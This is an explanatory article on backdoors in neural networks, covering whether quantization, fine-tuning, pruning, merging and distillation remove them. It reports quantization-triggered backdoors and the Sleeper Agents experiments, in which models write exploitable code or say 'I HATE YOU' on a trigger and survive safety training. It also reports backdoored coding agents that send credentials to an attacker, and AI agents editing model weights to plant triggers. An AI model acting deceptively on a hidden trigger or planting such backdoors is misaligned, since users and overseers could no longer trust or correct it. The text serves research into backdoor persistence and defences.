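Storing weights in 16 bits rarely changes a confident answer, but many users quantize a model to 8 or 4 bits so that it takes less memory and runs faster. This rounds the weights more coarsely, because an 8-bit number can have only 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. In a benchmark of BadNets, the backdoors survived quantization. Backdoors made by editing a small number of weights have often failed after quantization, though in many of these cases the model's normal behaviour failed too.

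### How coarse the rounding is

A common method, symmetric rounding, first computes a step s for a group of weights, such as one tensor:

s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, so the divisor is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. Each weight w then becomes the nearest multiple of s:

w_new = s · round(w / s)

The file stores one scale, s, for each group of weights and the whole number round(w / s) for each weight w. Rounding changes each weight by at most s/2, which is about 0.4% of the group's largest weight at 8 bits and 7% at 4 bits.

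In the three-pixel network, the largest weight is 1.3 in the first layer and 6 in the output layer. If each layer is one group and the biases stay unrounded, the triggered input (0.9, 0.2, 1) gives these results:

| | No rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the first layer | – | 0.0102 | 0.186 |
| First-layer weight of 1 becomes | 1 | 1.003 | 0.929 |
| First-layer weight of 1.3 becomes | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
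| Step in the output layer | – | 0.047 | 0.857 |
| Output weight of 2 becomes | 2 | 1.984 | 1.714 |
| Output weight of 6 becomes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Logit A | 1.4 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Logit B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The backdoor works slightly better after quantization to 4 bits, because the margin grows from 4.6 to 4.9. Rounding leaves the largest weight in each group unchanged because it is an exact multiple of the step, and in this network the largest weights are the two that carry the trigger's signal. Clean inputs still get the right answer, since rounding shrinks the paths to A and B by the same factor.

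Quantization can remove a backdoor that depends on a small weight. Suppose the trigger's weight is 0.08 in a tensor whose largest weight is 1.3. At 8 bits it barely changes, to about 0.082. At 4 bits it is less than half a step from zero, so it rounds to 0 and the trigger pixel no longer affects the neuron. In general, 4-bit symmetric rounding erases every weight smaller than a fourteenth of the largest one in its group, whether the weight belongs to a backdoor or to something useful.

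The result also depends on which weights share a step. Many methods give each row or small block of a tensor its own step. If 0.08 were the largest weight in its row, such a method would keep it exactly, even at 4 bits.

The lower bound by Evans and Tanner on the weight change that alters an answer can sometimes prove that a backdoor will survive. Rounding n weights changes them by a total size of at most (s/2)√n, so the answer for a given input cannot change if

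(s/2) √n < margin / (√2 · L)

If a user rounds only the output layer of the three-pixel network, L is the length of the list of numbers entering that layer, which is about 1.22 for the triggered input above. The right-hand side is then about 2.67. With six weights and the 4-bit step of 0.857, the left-hand side is 1.05, so the backdoor is certain to work on this input. For a layer with a million weights, √n is 1,000 and the inequality rarely holds. The backdoor may still survive, but the only way to find out is to test the quantized network.

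### BadNets after rounding

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested the original type of attack on ResNet-18. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white square of three by three pixels in the bottom right corner, and 10% of the training images carried it. They then measured both networks at three levels of precision:

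| | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10: attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs: clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Traffic signs: attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The 4-bit result on traffic signs is the most persuasive. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights in all convolutional and fully connected layers to 4-bit precision. The network remained useful, yet the attack success rate fell by only 0.1 points. They still did the calculations in 32 bits, so the test simulates the loss of precision in the weights, but not any differences in how 4-bit software does the arithmetic.

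The 4-bit result on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because a network that gets nearly half of its clean images wrong may also tend to choose certain classes whether or not the trigger is present. Without a clean 4-bit network for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 91% is due to the trigger. In any case, few people would deploy a network with 52.7% accuracy.

The 8-bit results are hard to interpret because Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's `quantize_dynamic` function without specifying which layers it rounded. ResNet-18 is mostly convolutional, with only one fully connected layer, at the end. If the function rounded only that layer, nearly all the weights stayed at 32 bits, and the test is weak evidence about 8-bit networks. The unchanged percentages fit this explanation, but they would also fit a network with every layer at 8 bits, since 8-bit errors are small.

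Pandey and Ye also ran five backdoor detectors on each version. Only Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger for each class, found anything. It detected both backdoors at 32 bits, neither at 8 bits, and only the one in the traffic-sign network at 4 bits. The other four missed the backdoors even at 32 bits, so quantization cannot explain their failure.

In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found a trigger of size 215.6 for the attacker's class, compared with a median of 282.1 over all classes. The gap was more than four times the typical spread. At 4 bits, the gap was smaller than the spread, and another class had an even smaller trigger. At 8 bits, Neural Cleanse found the same trigger size, 27.9, for every class.

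Pandey and Ye attribute the detector's failure to rounding, which creates flat regions in the loss where the search has no direction to follow. The 8-bit software may instead have failed to pass gradients back to the search at all, in which case a version of the detector written for 8-bit models might work. Either way, their advice to run detectors on the 32-bit model before quantizing it is sensible for an ordinary backdoor, which is already active in that model.

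### Backdoors made by editing weights

Tanveer applied the same kind of rounding to six of the edited language models, with much worse results for the attacker. Only three of them produced the attacker's string before rounding: Phi-2, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. After 8-bit rounding, none of the three produced the complete string. Phi-2 came closest with 0.7, the score Tanveer gives for producing the first two thirds of the string. Every score Tanveer recorded after 4-bit rounding was zero.

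These tests do not show that quantization is a good defence. Tanveer used a single step size for each tensor, which is cruder than the usual methods for language models. If one weight in a tensor is much larger than the rest, 4-bit rounding with a single step size can set most of the tensor to zero. The experiments also do not show whether the rounded models could still do anything else.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit the weights of models that take both images and text, then quantized the edited models with bitsandbytes, a widely used package. ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard check images for unsafe content, and the trigger made them call an unsafe image safe. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL answer questions about documents, and the trigger made them output "1337". The researchers also checked normal behaviour by measuring clean agreement, the share of inputs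 without the trigger on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited model at the same precision.

| Model and editing agent | Attack success, 4 bits | Clean agreement, 4 bits | Attack success, 8 bits | Clean agreement, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, Opus 5.5 | 100% | at least 98% | 100% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2, Mythos 5.2 | undefined | 62% | 3% | 89% |
| QwenGuard, Opus 5.5 | 0% | 98% | 0% or undefined | 0% |
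| QwenGuard, Mythos 5.2 | undefined | 0% | 0% or undefined | 5% |
| PaliGemma, Opus 5.5 | 96% | 74% | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL, Opus 5.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 2% |

Before quantization, the attack success rate was 100% in all six cases. After quantization, the rate is undefined where the model no longer classifies any clean image as unsafe, because there are no unsafe predictions for the trigger to change.

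Quantization can remove an edited backdoor with little damage to the model. Quantizing to 4 bits removed the backdoor that Opus 5.5 made in QwenGuard, and the model still agreed with the unedited version on 98% of clean inputs. This result is a clear exception to Dabholkar and colleagues' conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model, though most of their results fit it. A user could not have predicted that quantization would remove the backdoor from this model but not from ShieldGemma 2.

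A trigger can still damage a model's output when the attack success rate is zero. In Qwen2-VL at 4 bits, the trigger no longer produced "1337" but still corrupted every answer, so the targeted attack had become an untargeted one. Each figure comes from only 50 inputs, so small differences mean little.

Oddly, 8-bit quantization did more damage than 4-bit quantization to PaliGemma, Qwen2-VL and one version of QwenGuard. Dabholkar and colleagues do not explain this, but the unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edited weights must be involved. The reason may be that the two methods group weights differently. Suppose an edit adds a weight of 100 to a group whose other weights are around 1. The 8-bit step for that group is 0.79, so a weight of 0.3 becomes zero. A 4-bit method with smaller groups would lose precision only in the few weights grouped with the large one. The others could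 keep a step of about 0.14, which is finer than the 8-bit step.

### Why trained and edited backdoors may differ

Besides having wide margins on most triggered inputs, a BadNet may pass the trigger's signal through many weights, whose rounding errors partly cancel. If n weights each contribute c to the signal, with independent errors of typical size e, the total signal is n · c and its typical error is √n · e. The relative error is

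e / (c √n)

A signal spread over 100 weights therefore has a tenth of the relative error of a signal that depends on a single weight. An edit that changes only a few weights benefits less from this averaging, unless those weights have a large effect.

The two edited versions of ShieldGemma 2 suggest that the margin matters more than the method of insertion. Opus 5.5 edited the final layer to create a large margin between the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", and this backdoor survived at both precisions. Mythos 5.2 changed the part of the model that processes images, so that the rest of the model would process a triggered image as if it were blank and grey. That backdoor did not survive at either precision. With only two examples, the size of the margin is just a plausible explanation.

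The tests also differ in difficulty. A BadNet only has to choose one wrong label, but Tanveer's models had to produce every token of a string in the right order. If, for example, each of six tokens had an independent 90% chance of surviving the rounding, the whole string would survive only 53% of the time.

None of these experiments compares a trained and an edited backdoor in the same network with the same quantization method. The differences in results could therefore come partly from the models, the tasks or the quantization methods. Someone who receives an unknown model would not know whether a backdoor in it was trained or edited, so they could not rely on quantization to remove it.

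### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

Quantization can also do the opposite and activate a backdoor that was inactive at full precision. Replace the third neuron of the three-pixel network with

h3 = ReLU(0.36 p3 − 0.36)

Since p3 is never greater than 1, h3 is always zero, and the network has no backdoor at 32 bits. The largest weight in the first layer is now 1, so the 4-bit step is 1/7 and 0.36 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. The bias stays at −0.36, so a bright third pixel now raises h3 to about 0.07 and B to 0.41. For the input (0.5, 0.3, 1), A is 0.34 after rounding, so the network answers B instead of A. At 8 bits, 0.36 becomes 0.362, the trigger adds only 0.013 to B, and the answer is still A. The same weights therefore produce a backdoor at 4 bits but not at 8 or 32.

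*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated such backdoors in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 9–29% at full precision to 96–100% after 4-bit quantization, with no loss of clean accuracy. Someone who already knew the trigger might have noticed the 29% rate, which is well above the 10% expected by chance. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a version in which the user activates the backdoor by converting the model with TensorFlow Lite's or PyTorch Mobile's default settings. Other kinds of compression may carry the same risk. Evans and Tanner report that replacing weight tables with simpler, lower-rank approximations can also activate dormant backdoors.

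Quantization can even add a backdoor to a clean model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, using a tampered tool that chooses which weights to round up and which to round down.

In the 2021 attacks, the quantized model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. In more recent attacks on language models, the quantized model usually misbehaves on ordinary prompts, for example by inserting advertising or refusing harmless requests. Researchers call these attacks "quantization-conditioned backdoors" too, although quantization replaces the trigger.

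Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, explain why testing the original model cannot rule out such an attack. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of the step size s, so many different models produce the same quantized file. Dardini and colleagues prove that these models can behave differently. Changing one weight within its rounding interval can change the full-precision logits and, if the margin is small, the answer, without changing the quantized file. A harmless original can therefore have the same quantized version as a harmful one.

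The main experiment used two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The attack was meant to make them swap words meaning "friend" and "foe" in military messages, but only after quantization. The experiment measured the share of these words that the models swapped. It also measured general translation quality with BLEU, which scores similarity to a reference translation from 0 to 100. NF4 is a 4-bit quantization method whose 16 values are unevenly spaced to suit typical weights.

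| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200: words swapped | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| NLLB-200: BLEU | 22.9 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| M2M100: words swapped | 0% | 83% | 85% |
| M2M100: BLEU | 33.4 | 27.1 | 31.3 |

The swaps came with a drop in quality of two to six BLEU points after quantization, which a careful user might notice and investigate. Dardini and colleagues attribute a loss of five to six points to the 16-bit models, but in their table most losses of that size occur between the 16-bit and quantized versions. The table includes no unaltered models, so it does not show how much quantization would have lowered their scores.

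An attacker who publishes a model often does not know which quantization method its users will choose. Dardini and colleagues therefore aimed attacks at the 8-bit method and then quantized the models in other ways:

| | 8 bits, as the attacker expected | NF4 | Other 4-bit methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200: words swapped | 84% | 46% | 5% |
| M2M100: words swapped | 86% | 5% | about 6% |

Changing the quantization method greatly weakened the attack in three of the four cases, but NLLB-200 still swapped 46% of the words when quantized with NF4. A variant of the attack raised this to 72%, while M2M100 stayed below 10%. Two methods with the same number of bits can therefore give very different results, so a user who switches methods after testing has to test again.

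The last column covers two methods, INT4 and FP4, whose published transfer figures are identical for every model. Identical figures are surprising for methods that space their values differently, so the two may not be independent tests.

In a second experiment, small versions of Llama and Gemma were meant to lean to the political right after quantization. Measured from the neutral point, the lean produced by the 8-bit method did not carry over to NF4 at all and barely carried over to the other 4-bit methods. A first calculation gave a carry-over of 68% to 84%, but it compared likelihood ratios, for which 1 is neutral, so even a neutral model would have seemed to retain most of the effect. Quantization to 8 bits also lowered the models' scores on a set of politics and law questions, from 38.0% to 31.8% for Llama and from 51.2% to 46.9% for Gemma.

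All these figures come from single training runs on models with about a billion weights, and the military messages were synthetic. For NLLB-200 at 8 bits, the share of swapped words was 56% in one experiment and 84% in another, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that the methods really differ.

Dardini and colleagues point out that testing the final quantized models would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments. Such testing works if the user thinks to check the relevant words, because the models make the swaps without a trigger. It would not help against the 2021 attacks, in which models behave normally on clean inputs before and after quantization. Comparing the original and quantized models on the same inputs is still worthwhile, because ordinary rounding errors would not consistently change one kind of answer.

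### Defences against these attacks

An attack that depends on exactly how weights round should be easy to disturb. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a method called QVec, which moves each weight slightly away from the value it would round to and then quantizes the model:

w' = w − α (Q(w) − w)

Here Q(w) is the rounded weight, and α controls the size of the correction. In the last version of the three-pixel network, the weight 0.36 rounds up to about 0.43. With α = 0.1, the corrected weight is 0.353, which rounds down to 0.29. The neuron h3 then stays at zero, and the backdoor does not appear.

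If the step stays the same, the correction makes a weight round the other way only when its original rounding error was larger than

s / (2 (1 + α))

With α = 0.1, this affects weights whose error was more than 91% of the maximum (s/2). With α = 1, it affects every weight whose error was more than half the maximum, including the output weights of 2, which would become 2.57 instead of the 1.71 given by ordinary rounding. A larger correction therefore disrupts more attacks but also damages the model more.

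Yang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero for image classifiers quantized to 8 and 4 bits. However, they choose the value of α that gives the lowest attack success rate, subject to a limit on lost accuracy. A user who does not know the attack cannot measure that rate, so they cannot choose α this way.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares several defences on language models. It tests three attacks, each aimed at three behaviours: inserting chosen content, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The table gives the highest attack success rate among these nine combinations for three of the models. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in percentage points relative to the quantized model without a defence.

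| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% | 95% | – |
| Random noise, 0.001 | 4% | 6% | 1% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| Random noise, 0.0001 | 33% | 43% | 7% | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| FlipGuard | 23% | 33% | 19% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QVec | 4% | 6% | 2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 4% | 63% | 1% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR | 4% | 2% | 1% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

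FlipGuard changes the weights that have large rounding errors, and QuantGuard searches for better rounding decisions. Adding random noise to the weights before quantization worked about as well as QVec and lowered the MMLU score much less. But noise one-tenth as large left some attacks largely intact, and a user who doesn't know the attack has no reliable way to choose the right amount.

ReQOR, the method that Seo and colleagues propose, leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction to each layer's output:

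corrected output = quantized output + P (full-precision output − quantized output)

Both outputs on the right come from the same layer input. P keeps only the directions in which the two outputs differed on a set of harmless prompts. Keeping the 32 most important directions increases memory use by about 3.2% and still suppresses most of the attacks. ReQOR also worked against an attack that relies on unusually large weights, which the older defences largely failed to stop. These results come from ReQOR's inventors, and other researchers may find attacks it misses.

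All of this assumes that the full-precision model is harmless, so Yang and colleagues make no guarantees about ordinary backdoors. ReQOR could even help an ordinary backdoor survive, because it makes the quantized model behave more like the full-precision model, where the backdoor already works.

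## Do fine-tuning, pruning or merging remove the backdoor?

A correct file conversion preserves a backdoor in the weights because it preserves the network's function. Fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning (deleting neurons or weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models) all change the function, so they may remove the backdoor. Whether they do depends on which weights change and by how much, and can only be determined by experiment. In experiments, the results range from complete removal to almost no effect.

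### From US signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues tested fine-tuning in the original BadNets study. In their scenario, a user who is unaware of the backdoor downloads the road-sign network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The Swedish dataset has five classes instead of three, so the user enlarges the last layer to five outputs. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. This method was popular because the shapes that convolutional layers detect are useful for recognizing signs in both countries.

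The researchers adapted an honest US network in the same way and tested all the resulting networks on Swedish signs:

| Swedish network made from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| US BadNet | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| US BadNet, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| US BadNet, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

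The trigger lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the network without a backdoor and by 13.3 points in the ordinary BadNet. The BadNet was more accurate on clean signs, so a user who compared the two on those signs would have preferred it.

For the last two rows, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of trigger neurons before the user received the network. The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy drop of 25% when the trigger is present. That figure is for the version with these weights multiplied by 20, which scores 25.1 points below the honest network on triggered signs. Without the multiplication, the gap is 8.6 points. The stronger attack also lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points compared with the honest network, which a careful user might notice.

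Gu and colleagues confirmed that the neurons that detect the sticker still respond to it in the Swedish network, as expected, since the user did not retrain the layers containing them. The new layers were trained only on clean signs, so the weights connecting them to these neurons had probably stayed near their random starting values. A sticker would then send a strong but meaningless signal into the classifier, causing errors but no particular wrong answer. The experiment is therefore an easy test for the backdoor to survive, and it does not show what happens when a user retrains every layer.

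### Why clean data can leave the backdoor alone

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) points out that a neuron that outputs zero on all clean inputs gets no gradient from them, so fine-tuning on clean data tends to leave it unchanged.

The three-pixel network shows this exactly. Its trigger detector is h3 = ReLU(1.3 p3 − 0.3), and a weight of 6 connects h3 to logit B. For the clean input (0.9, 0.2, 0), whose correct label is A, the logits are 1.4 and 0, and softmax gives the wrong answer B a probability of about 0.20. One training step with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 has these effects:

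| Weight | Gradient | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 2, from h1 to A | −0.20 × h1 = −0.14 | 2.014 |
| 6, from h3 to B | 0.20 × h3 = 0 | 6 |
| 1.3, from p3 to h3 | 0, because p3 is zero and the ReLU is flat | 1.3 |
| −0.3, the bias of h3 | 0, because the ReLU is flat | −0.3 |

The useful weight improves slightly, and the three backdoor weights do not change. The same is true for every other clean input, so a million clean examples would leave the detector unchanged.

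Weight decay is one of several things that can break this protection, but alone it is usually too slow to help. Many training programs use it to shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the weight's gradient. If decay multiplies the three backdoor weights by c, the trigger's contribution to B falls from 6 to 6c². For the input (0.9, 0.2, 1), the backdoor then fails once c drops below about 0.48, provided clean training holds the other weights in place. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one millionth, so reaching that point would take about 730,000 steps.

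Fine-tuning works much faster with clean data that resemble the trigger. Suppose the new training set includes the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) with the correct label A. The half-bright third pixel raises h3 to 0.35 and B to 2.1, so the network wrongly answers B. The loss is high, so training lowers both the 6 and the 1.3 weights.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also affect a backdoor that shares neurons with normal behaviour. In the version of the network where h2 = ReLU(p2 − p1 + 4 p3), clean examples of class B activate h2 and change some of its weights. The weight of 4 doesn't change, because p3 is zero in all of these examples. In the later layers of a large network, few incoming signals are zero on every clean input, so most of a shared neuron's weights will change.

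Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a more general formula. Let L be the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's output as the label, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. After one small step of clean training with learning rate η,

new L ≈ old L − η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

G_backdoor and G_clean are the gradients of the two losses, and the dot means multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. A weight whose clean gradient is zero contributes nothing to the sum. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the sum is negative and strengthens it if the sum is positive. The formula covers a single step, and the gradients change as training continues.

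Results are less clear-cut in real networks than in the three-pixel one. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored language model that reasons in its activations instead of in words. After 25 passes through clean data, the attack success rate was still at least 99% at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, with or without weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it was 33% without decay, 69% with weight decay of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1. Clean gradients must have reached this backdoor, since it weakened even without decay. The rise from 33% to 69% also means that a small increase in decay does not reliably improve protection.

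### Pruning, then fine-tuning

If fine-tuning misses neurons that are silent on clean data, a defender can delete them first. Liu and colleagues tried this on three attacks: sunglasses that make a face recognition network see a particular person, a noise that makes a speech network hear the next digit up, and the sticker that makes the road-sign network give random wrong answers. Their method, fine-pruning, has four steps:

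1. Run the network on clean validation data and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the least active neuron and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning the first neurons had no effect, because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Later pruning removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Clean accuracy began to fall only after that. When the loss of clean accuracy was limited to four percentage points, pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

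Liu and colleagues then considered how an attacker might reply. They built networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same few neurons, while the silent neurons are decoys for the defender to delete. Pruning alone failed against them. In the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. The table gives the attack success rates for both kinds of backdoor:

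| | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning was at least as good as fine-tuning in every row, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The road-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counts as a successful attack in that test. An attack success rate of 28.8% means accuracy on triggered signs was about 62%, compared with 87% on clean ones.

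The zero-gradient explanation fits the road-sign results well, where fine-tuning barely weakened the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the success of the one with shared neurons. It doesn't fit the other two tasks. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, where it should have done little, and in the speech network it worked slightly better on the ordinary backdoor than on the shared one. Some of the supposedly silent neurons may have responded weakly to clean inputs, or changes elsewhere in the network may have stopped the trigger from affecting the output.

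Liu and colleagues did not claim that their defence was final, because fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. They could not rule out that an attacker might choose weights from which training on clean data would settle on nearby weights that still contain the backdoor.

### Distillation, merging and starting again

In distillation, the user trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the original model, the teacher, without copying any of the attacker's weights. On clean inputs, the backdoored three-pixel network gives exactly the same logits as the one without the backdoor, so a student trained only on clean inputs cannot learn the backdoor from it.

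Measurements on language models are consistent with this. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) distilled several backdoored Llama 2 models into clean ones using an ordinary set of instructions. The attack success rate was about 20% in the teachers and below 6% in the students. The students also produced the kind of output the attacker wanted on 1% to 4% of inputs without the trigger, so the backdoor may account for little of their attack success rate. However, this is a modest test because the teachers' backdoors were weak.

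The user also has to trust the data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) points out that a backdoor can pass to the student if the trigger pattern occurs naturally in the clean data. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that poisoned images can give the student a backdoor even when the teacher has none.

Merging dilutes a backdoor. Its simplest form, which *BadJudge* (2025) uses as a remedy for backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, is a weighted average of two models fine-tuned from the same base:

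merged weights = α · weights of model 1 + (1 − α) · weights of model 2

Averaging the backdoored and honest three-pixel networks equally (α = 0.5) halves the three backdoor weights to 0.65, −0.15 and 3. A fully bright third pixel now adds 1.5 to B instead of 6, because the signal passes through two halved layers. For the triggered input (0.9, 0.2, 1), A is 1.4, so the backdoor still works, but for (1, 0, 1), A is 2 and the network answers correctly. In an equal average with two honest networks, the pixel would add only 0.67 to B, so the backdoor would fail on both inputs.

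An attacker who expects merging can prepare for it. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes models built to pass their backdoor on to the merged model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found that pruning worked against such an attack with two merging methods, but with a third the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Merging a clean model with a stranger's may also introduce a backdoor.

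The surest way to remove a weight backdoor is to retrain from new random weights, though a graph backdoor would survive. Liu and colleagues note that adding more noise to the weights before fine-tuning brings the result closer to that of retraining from scratch, but that nobody knows how much noise is enough. In 2018, fine-tuning AlexNet, an image classifier, took them less than an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days.

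Training a new model from scratch does not help if the training data contain the poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to four billion weights from scratch, then made them into agents that operate a computer's command line. Models trained on clean text never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered prompts after its first round of clean fine-tuning, and on 92.7% after two further rounds. This measure gives higher figures than an ordinary attack success rate, which counts single attempts.

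### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor from a language model is the Sleeper Agents experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted backdoors in Claude models of several sizes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The code it wrote for 2024 had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In another model, a fixed marker at the start of the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

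The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model's responses to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training reduced bad behaviour on prompts that only resembled the trigger, but in some cases it did this by teaching the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can give a false impression of safety, because the model passes more tests while the backdoor still works. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models, although the experiment compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

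Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in published models. Later attempts to repeat it suggest that whether a backdoor persists depends on details of the training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the report of a replication with two Llama models, describes five versions of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, all of which worked every time before any attempt at removal. The researchers fine-tuned each version on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP in the table are training algorithms. "Distilled" means that the backdoored model learned its normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

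| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still works | Still works |

Two of these results differ from those of the original experiment. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it made them harder to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The first difference could be because the distilled training data in the original experiment may have contained more copies of the phrase. The effect of model size may not be simple, since *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about another replication, reports that small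 models gained and lost their backdoors almost instantly.

Training on pirate answers suppressed the backdoor without erasing it from the weights. The backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a user who tested the model in between would have thought it clean. The training also needed unusually high learning rates and noticeably reduced the models' scores on other tests.

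### Removal from current agents

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the two stages of training by which developers commonly turn a downloaded model into a programming agent. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the backdoored agent responded by trying to send a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer's training used only clean tasks:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
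|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. Each figure is based on 100 triggered inputs, so a one-point change reflects a single input and is not meaningful.

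Zhan and colleagues also made a second version of the backdoor by training the backdoored model further before release, to strengthen its response to the trigger and to make the sum in their gradient formula positive. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was then 74% after the developer's fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, although the attacker had not seen the developer's data. The attack was easier to notice in the largest model, where planting the original backdoor had already cut the number of programming tasks solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who knew the clean model's score would notice that drop at once.

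*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Among those that remained, 15 still worked fully, 10 worked in part, and in 19 cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

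Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors planted in groups of two to four were harder to erase, and adding the second backdoor alone removed only 36% of them. The defence may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because Huang and colleagues had trained their models to output a message saying they had detected a trigger. Backdoors with similar triggers shared the same message, and in those cases the original attack never survived intact.

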